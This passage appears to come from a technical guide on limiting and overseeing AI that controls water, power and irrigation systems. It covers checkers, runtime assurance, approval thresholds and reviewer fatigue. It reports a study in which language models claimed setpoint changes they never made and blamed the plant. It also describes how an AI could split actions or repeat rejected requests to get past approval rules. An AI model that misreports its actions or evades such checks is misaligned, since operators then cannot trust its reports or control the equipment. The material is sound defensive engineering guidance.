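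A technical report describes methods but sets no requirements, so a deployer can't claim to comply with it. ISO/IEC is developing a successor with the same scope, the TS 22440 series, whose first part is reserved for requirements. The part with examples of application was still a committee draft in April 2026, when the comment period closed.

### Ways to enforce a limit

| Limit | How the deployer enforces it | What can still go wrong |
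|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The AI's account has no permission to write | Operators follow bad advice |
| One-way data transfer | A device passes data out of the control network and cannot pass anything back | Operators follow bad advice |
| Permitted-command list | A checker drops every command that isn't on the list | Permitted commands combine badly |
| Maximum and minimum setpoints | The checker or local controller refuses values outside the range | A permitted value is wrong for the conditions |
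| Rate-of-change limit | The checker caps the size of each step and the time between steps | The setpoint slowly drifts to the edge of the range |
| Daily total | A counter blocks further changes or doses once they reach a cap | The AI uses up the total early and can't act later |
| Geographic boundary | A separate positioning unit shuts off the machine outside a mapped area | The position is wrong, or a chemical drifts across the boundary |

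CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection into the network. The strictest version uses a data diode, for example an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the network's end and only a receiver at the AI's end. An AI that receives its data this way can only advise. To let the AI act, the deployer has to add a return path for its commands, which should pass through a checker that the AI can't reconfigure or bypass.

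A geographic boundary needs a margin for errors and delays. For example, a crop sprayer might move at 3 metres per second, with a position error of up to 2 metres. If the nozzles take half a second to close, the sprayer travels another 1.5 metres, and the wind may carry droplets 10 metres. The cut-off line should then be at least 13.5 metres inside the edge of the field.

### A checker for pump pressures

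Suppose a waterworks lets an AI propose a new pressure every five minutes for one pumping station. A short program, the checker, runs on a separate computer that the AI can't log in to. The pump's local controller accepts setpoints only from the checker and the operators' consoles.

The waterworks allows pressures from 3 to 6 bar. It needs 6 bar to fight a large fire, but on an ordinary day that pressure would increase leaks. Each pressure change can be at most 0.1 bar, and a day's increases and decreases together can total no more than 3 bar.

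The step size depends on how long staff need to notice and correct a fault. The highest normal pressure is 4.4 bar, so a faulty AI would need 16 steps of 0.1 bar to reach 6 bar, and the last step would come 75 minutes after the first. If staff can correct the fault within an hour, the pressure will not get that high. With steps of 0.2 bar, they would have only 35 minutes.

| Setpoint now | The AI's proposal | The checker's response |
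|---|---|---|
| 4.2 bar | 4.3 bar | Accepts it |
| 4.3 bar | 4.9 bar | Clips it to 4.4 bar, the largest permitted step |
| 4.4 bar | 7.5 bar | Rejects it as outside the range and raises an alarm |
| 4.4 bar | 4.5 bar, based on a reading 20 minutes old | Rejects it because the data are out of date |
| 4.4 bar | Switch off a different pump | Rejects it because the command isn't on the list |
| 4.4 bar | 4.3 bar, after 3 bar of changes that day | Rejects it and alerts an operator |

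Clipping is useful when a proposal is sensible but too large, but it can also hide a serious fault. If the checker clipped the request for 7.5 bar instead of rejecting it, the pump would move to 4.5 bar, then 4.6 and so on, and each command would look normal in the log. It is safer to clip small excesses, reject large ones, and hand the pump to fallback control after several rejections in a row. A rejection leaves the old setpoint in force, which may be wrong if demand has changed.

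The daily total guards against a fault that the other limits allow. A malfunctioning AI could switch the pressure between 4.3 and 4.4 bar every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which would wear out pipes and valves. Every command would be within the range and the step limit, but the daily total would stop the switching after 30 changes, or two and a half hours.

### Language models changing setpoints on a real plant

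In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested a checker of this kind on a working plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They gave language models a goal, such as warming the chamber by 0.6 °C, and allowed them to change one setpoint per run. The checker compared each command with the permitted setpoint, its range, a maximum step size, hourly and cumulative change limits, and a waiting time. It also checked whether a person had recently written a value to the plant. If a command passed, the checker wrote the value, read it back and logged it. The models had to learn the limits from the checker's refusals.

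In 14 runs, the checker received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of those refused were for a setpoint the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The models still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 runs.

Some refusals blocked reasonable actions. Eleven of the 25 commands tried to change the temperature of the chilled water, which should be adjusted together with the supply air, according to the plant's own operating knowledge. The cumulative limit was also tight, allowing the supply-air setpoint to move by 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by only about 0.5 °C, although the target band began at 0.3 °C.

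In at least four runs, the models reported changes they had never made. In one run, a model reported five setpoint changes, four with read-back values, during more than three hours in which it issued no commands. When it found that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. Operators should therefore rely on the checker's log, never on the AI's own account. CISA and its partners also recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines.

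No unpermitted setpoint changed in any run, which is good evidence that the checker worked as designed. The runs don't show how much harm the checker prevented, because Joo and Kim made no runs without it, and the process was slow and fairly tolerant of errors.

A checker can also test a whole plan before the first command is sent. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language models that draft recovery plans for faults in process plants. Conventional software checks each plan against the interlocks, the operating limits and a simulation of the process. If no plan passes, a fallback takes over.

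Another option is to give the AI less to decide. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, favours leaving a certified controller in charge and letting the model adjust only the controller's parameters, within explicit bounds. The survey rates this design as the best trade-off between guarantees and capability, because the controller keeps its guarantees.

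### Handing control to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance monitors the state of the physical system, whereas a checker judges one command at a time, and it takes control away from the AI when that state gets too close to danger. The best-known design is the simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

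Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the monitor, not the AI, which may have millions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as letting the AI act only while the conditions for its safe use still hold.

The timing of the switch is the hard part. If the monitor waits until a limit is broken, the safe controller may be unable to recover. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculate the moment from a function h of the system's state. The function is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is positive, the safe controller can take over and keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each step, the monitor predicts the value of h at the end of the step if the AI's command goes ahead, then subtracts the largest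 possible error in the prediction. It switches to the safe controller if

predicted h − largest error ≤ 0

Suppose h is 0.30, each of the AI's commands lowers it by 0.10, and the largest error is 0.05. The first prediction is 0.20. Subtracting the error leaves 0.15, so the AI keeps control. The result is 0.05 at the second step and −0.05 at the third, so the monitor switches control away from the AI before the third command runs, while h is still 0.10. It also switches if the system is about to leave the range in which the error estimate is valid. The AI regains control only when h is large enough to stay positive for several more steps, which prevents constant switching.

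Damare and colleagues applied the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. A neural network controlled the voltage at a solar installation, with a conventional controller as the safe backup. They report that the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. Their proof assumes that the microgrid starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover, and it applies to a real microgrid only to the extent that the mathematical model is accurate.

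### Violations and lost savings in simulations

Limits usually reduce the performance that made the AI attractive. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this reduction in a simulation of pumps that fill rooftop tanks on tall buildings. The AI saves money and reduces carbon emissions by pumping when electricity is cheap and clean, but the tanks also supply water for firefighting, so they shouldn't run low.

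Their method uses a conventional controller as a reference. Each hour, the software works out which pumping volumes would keep the AI's accumulated risk below a fixed multiple of the reference controller's risk, and restricts the AI to those volumes. Risk grows with the square of the tank's distance from half full and with the square of the energy used in an hour. The table gives results for 20 buildings over a year. The last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers added random noise to water demand.

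| Controller | Average energy cost | Average carbon | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reference | $7,344 | 17,994 kg | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| AI without limits | $6,169 | 16,123 kg | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| AI trained to respect a safety constraint | $6,584 | 16,820 kg | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| AI limited to 1.4 times the reference's risk | $6,872 | 17,037 kg | 2.76 | 4.36 |
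| AI limited to 1.8 times the reference's risk | $6,690 | 16,526 kg | 3.40 | 5.68 |

Without limits, the AI saved $1,175 compared with the conventional controller. The stricter limit cut that saving by 60 per cent, to $472, and the looser limit cut it by 44 per cent. But the limited AI never broke the safety rule, while Yang and colleagues report a high rate of violations for the AI without limits. The AI that had learned the rule only in training also broke it often, which supports the case against relying on penalties.

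However, the safety rule only ensures that the AI is not much riskier than the conventional controller. It doesn't guarantee that a tank never runs low. The researchers also multiplied the water demand of low-rise university buildings by ten to imitate high-rise ones, so the dollar figures are only a rough guide.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that an AI can eventually perform as well with a safety filter as without one, if the filter is permissive enough and is already active during training. In tests on two benchmark tasks, neither involving grids or water, a filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations, while one that used a trained neural network allowed some.

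Results for power grids are more mixed. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated a small grid that loses a power line. AI without a filter kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 time steps on average. With a filter, the grid ran for an average of 158 steps, but the most heavily loaded line still reached an average of 1.14 times its limit. According to the paper's appendix, the filter replaced a rejected action with no action, and doing nothing can't relieve a line that is already overloaded. The evidence is thin because each test had 20 simulated runs and the paper still contains placeholder text for missing charts.

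Other grid simulations show that a filter is limited by the equipment it controls. In *Power System CBFs* (2026), a filter reduced the worst voltage violation on a standard test grid by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it within the permitted control range. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) found that the grid's frequency could still leave its safe range if the filter reacted too slowly or if the inverters, which feed solar or battery power into the grid, were already at full output.

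### Wrong readings and harmful commands within the limits

The checker at the pumping station limits the setpoint, not the pressure in the pipe. If the pressure gauge reads 1.5 bar too low, the local controller runs the pump harder until the gauge shows the target. A setpoint of 4.6 bar then produces 6.1 bar in the pipe, which is above the maximum, even though every number the checker receives is acceptable. Wrong readings do happen. A series of equipment stops at Joo and Kim's plant began when a humidity reading was stuck at zero.

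A second gauge of a different type would reveal the error if the checker compares the two readings and stops accepting commands when they disagree. CISA and its partners similarly suggest using alternative sensors to create points where a person can intervene. The safety system's own gauge adds protection, but only against pressures high enough to trigger that system.

A command can also be harmful even when every reading is correct. Two permitted settings can be dangerous together, such as a low chlorine dose and a high flow through the treatment tank, which leaves the chlorine less time to kill bacteria. A limit on each setting wouldn't prevent this, so the checker needs a rule for the combination. Engineers can write such rules only for combinations they have thought of. A checker at one site also can't detect the total effect of many sites, such as all the farms that drain into one lake.

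Sometimes the right limit depends on the situation. At the pumping station, a pressure of 6 bar is necessary during a large fire but wasteful on an ordinary night. Lowering the maximum to 4.5 bar would prevent the waste but could leave firefighters short of water. The waterworks could let the AI set pressures up to 4.5 bar on its own and require an operator's approval for anything higher.

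## Setting the threshold for human approval

The limit of 4.5 bar at the pumping station is an approval threshold. The waterworks could have chosen 5 bar instead, or sent every proposal to an operator. Experts disagree about how often a person should have to approve proposals.

### Approving every action or only some

The North American electricity industry leans towards having people approve every AI action. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, said in a November 2024 white paper that operators should have the final input on AI-generated actions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, similarly describes machine learning in real-time operations as support for operators' decisions. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the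 regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, calls AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators" and lists human review of its recommendations among the ways to reduce risk.

Writers on AI agents are more inclined to limit how often people are asked for approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that routine work should proceed without review as long as it stays within limits declared in advance, partly because people review badly when requests are too frequent or too rushed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human approval for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or that the AI is unsure about.

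Others in the same field worry that people are already losing control of agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewers who look only at its output will miss many of its errors and nobody can list and test every sequence of actions in advance. Having a person approve each action doesn't necessarily provide this closer supervision.

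Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of work in mind. An operator can approve every proposal from software that suggests a few switching actions a day. With software as fast as K-water's, operators who had to approve every decision would click "approve" without really reviewing the proposals. NERC's position is a sensible default where proposals are few and can wait. Otherwise, the deployer has to choose which actions a person reviews.

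Huang and Zhou propose a three-stage gate. The first stage blocks every action that matches a "deny" rule, the second approves every remaining action that matches an "allow" rule, and the third sends the rest to a person. At the pumping station, the deny rules would block pressures outside 3 to 6 bar, the allow rules would approve anything up to 4.5 bar, and the operator would review the rest. Because the deny rules apply first, a carelessly written allow rule can't approve an action they block. Any action the engineers forgot to classify goes to a person by default.

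Engineers will disagree about which actions are safe enough for an allow rule. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of AI coding agents by risk and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, 0.52 means they agreed about 76 per cent of the time. Actions on a canal or a grid may be easier to classify than those of coding agents, but the deployer should still settle the classification in writing instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift.

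### Whether there is time to ask

Approval is possible only if a person can notice the request, understand it and answer while the action can still wait. The time available to interrupt an action can be much shorter, but it matters only if the AI acts first and a person has to stop it.

Control rooms already have conventions about how fast people can respond. Under NERC's standards, grid operators have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the limits that protect against cascading failure, and 15 minutes to restore the balance of supply and demand after the sudden loss of a large power station. Nuclear engineers in many countries follow a 30-minute rule, which requires a plant's automatic systems to be able to cope with an accident for the first half hour without operator action. The nuclear rule is a cautious design assumption, while the grid figures are deadlines that trained staff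 are expected to meet. Neither was written for AI approvals, but together they give a rough scale for how long people need to respond.

| How long the action can wait | Workable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Less than a minute | No approval of single actions; engineers approve the rule beforehand, and fixed limits contain mistakes |
| 1 to 30 minutes | Approval only where staff are always on duty and timed drills show that they answer fast enough |
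| 30 minutes to a day | Approval by the operator on duty |
| More than a day | Approval by a specialist, or by two people |

A farmer or ranger who gets an approval request on a phone will often respond more slowly than a control-room operator, so the deployer should measure how quickly its own staff respond, including at night.

Some grid events leave almost no time to act. ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies, reports in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) that NERC issued its highest level of alert after large computing loads cut their demand or began to oscillate within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses". The alert is about data centres as customers, not AI that controls the grid, but an AI that had to counteract such a swing could not wait for an operator's final input.

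### When a review is worth its cost

Human reviews of an AI's proposed actions, such as changes to an irrigation company's canal gates, take staff time, delay good actions and sometimes block them.

- p, the chance that a proposal is wrong, is 0.01.
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong proposal, is 0.6.
- L is the loss if a wrong proposal goes ahead.
- c, the cost of the review, is $40.
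- D, the cost of the delay, is $100.
- f, the chance that the reviewer rejects a good proposal, is 0.02.
- B, the benefit of a good proposal, is $500.

The review prevents an average loss of p × d × L. It costs c and D every time, and it also loses the benefit of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. Review is therefore better than letting the AI act by itself if

p × d × L > c + D + (1 − p) × f × B

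The right side is 40 + 100 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 500, or about $150, and the left side is 0.006 × L. Review is worth its cost if the possible loss is more than about $25,000. A gate change that could at worst wash out a $5,000 farm track can go ahead without review, but one that could flood a $60,000 pump house should wait for a person's approval. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to about $75,000.

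| Change to the example | Possible loss above which review beats no review |
|---|---|
| None | $25,000 |
| Reviewer catches 20 per cent of errors | $75,000 |
| One proposal in 1,000 is wrong | $250,000 |
| Five proposals in 100 are wrong | $5,000 |
| Delay costs nothing | $8,300 |
| Delay costs $2,000 | $342,000 |

The error rate p is often the hardest number to estimate. The company can estimate it from a trial in shadow mode, but even if 300 proposals in a row are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The company should therefore use the highest plausible rate. It can estimate d by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

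The formula only compares review with no review. A third option is to keep the AI away from the action and leave the gate to fallback control. If that counts as zero, an unreviewed action is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, which turns negative when L exceeds $49,500. A reviewed action is worth

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × B − p × (1 − d) × L − c − D

With the original figures, this is about $345 − 0.004 × L, which is negative when L is above about $86,000. For losses that large, the company does better without the AI's proposals, even if a reviewer checks them.

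With the weaker reviewer, whose detection rate is 20 per cent, review is never the best of the three options. Up to $49,500, the company does better to let the AI act by itself, and above that, to leave the action to fallback control. Adding a poor reviewer can therefore be a mistake if it leads the deployer to allow a risky action it would otherwise have ruled out.

The calculation also treats each action as separate. On a real canal, a wrong gate setting changes the water level that the AI reads before its next decision, so one error can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by asking what share of actions, a, should go unreviewed. If c is the cost of a review, h is the harm from one unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and β measures how strongly they do, the average cost per action is

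(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything if h is greater than c, and otherwise nothing. If they do spread and h is less than c, the cheapest share can lie in between, at

a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

In the book's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.78, so staff review about a fifth of all actions. These figures imply a β of about 1.3. The model includes no harm from reviewed actions, which amounts to assuming that reviewers catch everything. It still gives a reason to review a sample of routine decisions, even though none would justify a review on its own.

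### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Average loss is a poor guide to whether an action needs human review when the action could drown people or wipe out a species. Suppose engineers value the worst outcome of a dam release at $10 billion and estimate its chance at one in a hundred million. A review that catches 60% of errors would prevent an average loss of $60, less than the $150 it costs, so the release would go ahead without one. If the chance is instead one in a million, the review would prevent an average loss of $6,000 and be well worth its cost. The engineers could not find out by trial which estimate is right, because they would need about three million releases without an error to support even the larger one.

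An average also treats a certain loss of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million as equal. A small utility can pay $100 every day, but the larger loss would bankrupt it. The utility also keeps the savings from skipping the review, while the people who live below the dam bear most of the risk. When the possible loss is a species, putting a price on it is itself a problem, because whoever picks the dollar value has in effect already made the decision.

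Review may leave too much risk even when the formula favours it. If a wrong action would cost $10 million, p is 0.01 and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, review reduces the average loss per action from $100,000 to $40,000.

Deployers can use fixed rules to decide which actions need human approval. A briefing by the International Society of Automation (2025), an engineers' association, aims to establish "bright-line criteria" for which uses of AI in industrial control systems are acceptable. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, would send an action to a person if it is irreversible, costs more than the agent's budget, or the agent's confidence is too low. Any one of these is enough, so an irreversible action goes to a person even when the agent is highly confident. Singapore's government framework for AI agents also lists irreversible actions among its triggers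 for approval, along with high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user.

A second approver reduces the remaining risk, but how much depends on whether the two people judge independently. If each misses 40 per cent of errors independently, both miss 16 per cent. That rises to 28 per cent if the second approver copies the first one's decision half the time. The second approver should therefore review the request without knowing the first one's decision.

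Most irreversible actions on land can wait, so the delay from requiring two approvals does little harm. Emergency actions such as load shedding need a written exception, with conditions that engineers have approved beforehand.

### How many requests one person can handle

*Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two hypothetical guards for a coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a person for review and one that sends 500. The second puts more actions under review but gets worse results, because the reviewer's attention is limited.

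The alarm-management standards of the process industries offer a rough ceiling on how many approval requests an operator can handle. ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide, both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. These figures include every alarm in the control room, so an operator who already gets four alarms an hour has room for about two approval requests an hour at the acceptable rate. The real limit is probably lower, because judging a proposal will usually take longer than responding to a familiar alarm.

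At six approval requests an hour, one operator post staffed around the clock could handle 144 a day if it received no alarms. That is between 1 and 6 per cent of the decisions K-water's software would make.

The wait grows much faster than the number of requests. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around an average. In that model, the average time to an answer is the average review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. The table assumes that reviews take four minutes on average.

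| Requests per hour | Share of time spent on reviews | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |

If a gate change can wait ten minutes, staff can approve it in time when they get six requests an hour, but approval will often come too late when they get twelve. The queue also increases the losses from delay for every request in it, so the canal company has to recalculate its threshold once it knows how many requests the first one produces. If there are still too many, it can rank them by the average loss a review prevents and review only as many as its staff can handle, starting from the top. Any remaining requests that would be unsafe without a review should go to fallback control.

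*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period, and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. On physical equipment, slowing down only works for actions that can wait, and pausing an agent that runs a pump means something else must run the pump. Storms and heatwaves are likely to produce the most requests when staff are busiest, so the deployer should set the maximum for those conditions.

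### The AI's own confidence

Many designs send an action to a person when the AI's confidence falls below a set level, such as 95 per cent. The right level depends on what a mistake would cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler version of the approval formula, without delay or wrongly rejected proposals. If q is the chance that the AI is right and r is the chance that an error remains after review, review pays when

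q < 1 − r − c/L

With a review cost of $40 and r at 0.004, an action with a possible loss of $1,000 needs review only if q is below 95.6 per cent. For a possible loss of $100,000, the threshold rises to 99.56 per cent. A proposal with 99 per cent confidence would therefore proceed without review in the first case but need it in the second, so a single confidence threshold for all actions makes little sense.

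The rule also requires q to be a true probability. An AI is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the proposals to which it assigns 95 per cent confidence turn out to be right. According to the paper, good calibration on small parts of an answer doesn't carry over to the whole. If an AI is 99 per cent sure of each of ten steps in a plan for restoring power, and errors in the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is only about 90 per cent. The deployer should check the calibration of whatever the operator approves, which is usually the whole plan.

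A model's overall accuracy can hide differences between kinds of mistake. Dziho trained a demonstration model to predict which points on a small power network were at risk of voltage problems. It was right in 38 of 45 test cases (84 per cent). It was wrong in 2 of the 18 cases where it predicted a risk (11 per cent) and in 5 of the 27 where it predicted normal conditions (19 per cent). An operator who reviewed only the warnings would miss those five errors, which are the more dangerous kind. The test was tiny and used a single snapshot of the network, so the percentages are a poor guide to performance on a working grid.

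Raising the confidence an AI needs to act without approval may not reduce the risk of the actions it takes. If a level gauge sticks, for example, its steady readings could make the AI more confident than normal, fluctuating readings would. A higher threshold would then send sound proposals to a person and let faulty ones pass. Confidence is most useful as a reason to add a review when it is low, and it shouldn't cancel a review that the possible loss or the irreversibility of the action already requires.

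### Large actions split into small ones

If the canal company requires approval for any action with a possible loss above $25,000, a release that could cause $100,000 of damage has to wait, but five smaller releases that could each cause $20,000 of damage would all go ahead. Software that makes a new decision every five minutes splits all its actions this way, even without any intent to evade the rule.

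A running total catches some of these cases. In *Agent-Native Applications*, the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual, even if no single action required one. On physical equipment, the checker should keep the total, since an AI that kept its own could get it wrong, and should count over a moving period. If the pumping station's daily total restarts at midnight, the AI could make 30 changes shortly before midnight and another 30 after it, for a total of 60 in about five hours. A cap on any 24-hour period would stop it at 30.

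Adding up the possible losses can still mislead, because physical harm often starts suddenly. If ten releases each lower a reservoir by 20 centimetres, the first nine might do no damage and the tenth might strand fish. The approval rule should therefore also depend on the state the action would lead to. For example, the rule could require a person to approve any release that would take the reservoir below a set level.

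Operators can often approve a whole plan instead of each action. For example, a canal manager can approve tomorrow's gate schedule and how far each gate may deviate from it. The manager then sees the total effect and answers one request instead of dozens. The AI has to ask again only before moving a gate outside the agreed range. Because the manager approves the schedule based on today's forecast, the approval should lapse if the weather or the river changes by more than a stated amount.

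### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds in time. If the action goes ahead unless someone objects, the person is on the loop rather than in the loop, even if the design document says otherwise. If the action is dropped, a field can be left dry or a reservoir too full because the operator was asleep.

If a request for approval goes unanswered, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. With the canal's figures, this is positive when the loss L is below $49,500.

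| Possible loss | Before acting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below $25,000 | The AI acts without approval | Not applicable |
| $25,000 to $49,500 | The AI asks | The action goes ahead |
| $49,500 to $86,000 | The AI asks | The gate stays as it is |
| Above $86,000 | Fallback control or a person handles the gate | Not applicable |

The middle rows assume that the action will still be useful after the wait and that leaving the gate alone is harmless. Neither is true for a dam before a storm, when releasing water could flood the valley and so could holding it back. The dam's engineers can approve a smaller release in advance, to start if nobody answers the approval request. For an irreversible action, silence should count as approval only if waiting would also cause irreversible harm and the engineers have approved the response beforehand.

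The system can also try others before the deadline if the first person doesn't respond. For a request that can wait 30 minutes, it might call the operator on duty first, a deputy after 10 minutes and the shift manager after 20. The shift manager still needs time to understand the proposal, so a call two minutes before the deadline would be too late.

A storm that triggers an approval request may also cut the connection to the person who should answer it. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) counts a loss of monitoring or control at a control centre as a reportable event if it impairs real-time decisions for 30 continuous minutes or more. A 20-minute outage would not be reportable but could outlast the deadline of many requests. The checker or the local controller should therefore apply the timeout rule, since both can keep working when the link to the control room fails.

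Approvals should also expire. If an operator agrees to a gate change 40 minutes after the AI proposed it, the water level may have changed, so the checker should compare the command with fresh readings before passing it on.

The AI must not be able to get a rejected request approved by repeating it until someone accepts it. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors will let a wrong proposal through 40 per cent of the time. If the AI sends the same proposal to three such reviewers who judge it independently, and one acceptance is enough, the chance that it gets through is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. The checker should block repeats unless the readings have changed, and the reviewer of any new request should see who rejected the last one and why.

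## Making human review catch errors

The canal company's approval thresholds were based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the AI's wrong proposals. If reviewers caught only 20 per cent, review would no longer be worth having. The company can learn the true rate only by testing its reviewers.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over other evidence. It can lead an operator to accept wrong advice, for example by approving a pump pressure that contradicts the gauge beside it. It can also lead an operator to miss a problem, such as a tank slowly running dry, because the automation raised no alarm.

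Approval fatigue builds up over many requests. Someone who has approved 200 sound requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

Operators lose manual skill over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare failures, which are harder to handle. An operator who hasn't set a coagulant dose by hand for two years may no longer recognise a bad one.

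Long quiet periods make operators less aware of what the plant is doing. If an approval request arrives after six uneventful hours, the operator first has to work out the state of the tanks and pumps, and may approve the request before finishing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to describe how people who monitor a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approve by reflex. Improving the AI can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors, because they see fewer of them and get less practice.

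### Experiments with operators and doctors

There is little direct evidence from control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that AI decision support for transmission grids is still at an early stage. The European project AI4REALNET has prepared tests for power grids, railways and other networks. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the tests consist of 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, and software that simulates cyberattacks and failures. They can show how often operators accept wrong recommendations only if some scenarios include them.

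The review in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a study by Abbas and colleagues (2025) in which 47 people handled faults in a simulated chemical plant control room. The study used eye tracking, smartwatches, process logs and questionnaires to examine the effect of AI decision support. It reported that the support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. Both effects should help a reviewer, but neither is a measure of how many wrong recommendations a reviewer catches.

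The better evidence on whether human reviewers catch errors comes from other fields. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments, which were always right. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of those events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

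Professionals make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
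| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. These figures may be too pessimistic for a waterworks, because a pump operator often has a second instrument that shows the right answer and a radiologist does not. However, many of the students in the flight task followed the computer even though they had reliable instruments.

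Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found evidence that doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced an AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 examinations carried out without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

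People's reliance on a system can rise or fall as they get used to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A test in the first month after installation could therefore overstate or understate how much operators will rely on an AI a year later.

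### Approval rates for coding agents

AI coding agents ask their users for permission far more often than most control systems would. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so in effect they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

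The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't show that users approve carelessly. If 93 per cent of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 93 per cent, but so could a careless one who rejects 7 per cent at random. Telling them apart requires checking their decisions against the correct ones.

Data from coding agents apply only partly to control rooms. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so approving too quickly does little harm, and watching and interrupting the agent is often reasonable. This is rarely true when the agent controls a canal gate. Operators also have formal training and written procedures, and they may get six requests in an hour, while a programmer gets six in a few minutes. But habituation doesn't depend on the subject of the request. The coding data therefore give good reason to expect approval fatigue in control rooms where operators get many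 routine requests, though they can't reliably be used to estimate how many errors those operators will miss.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

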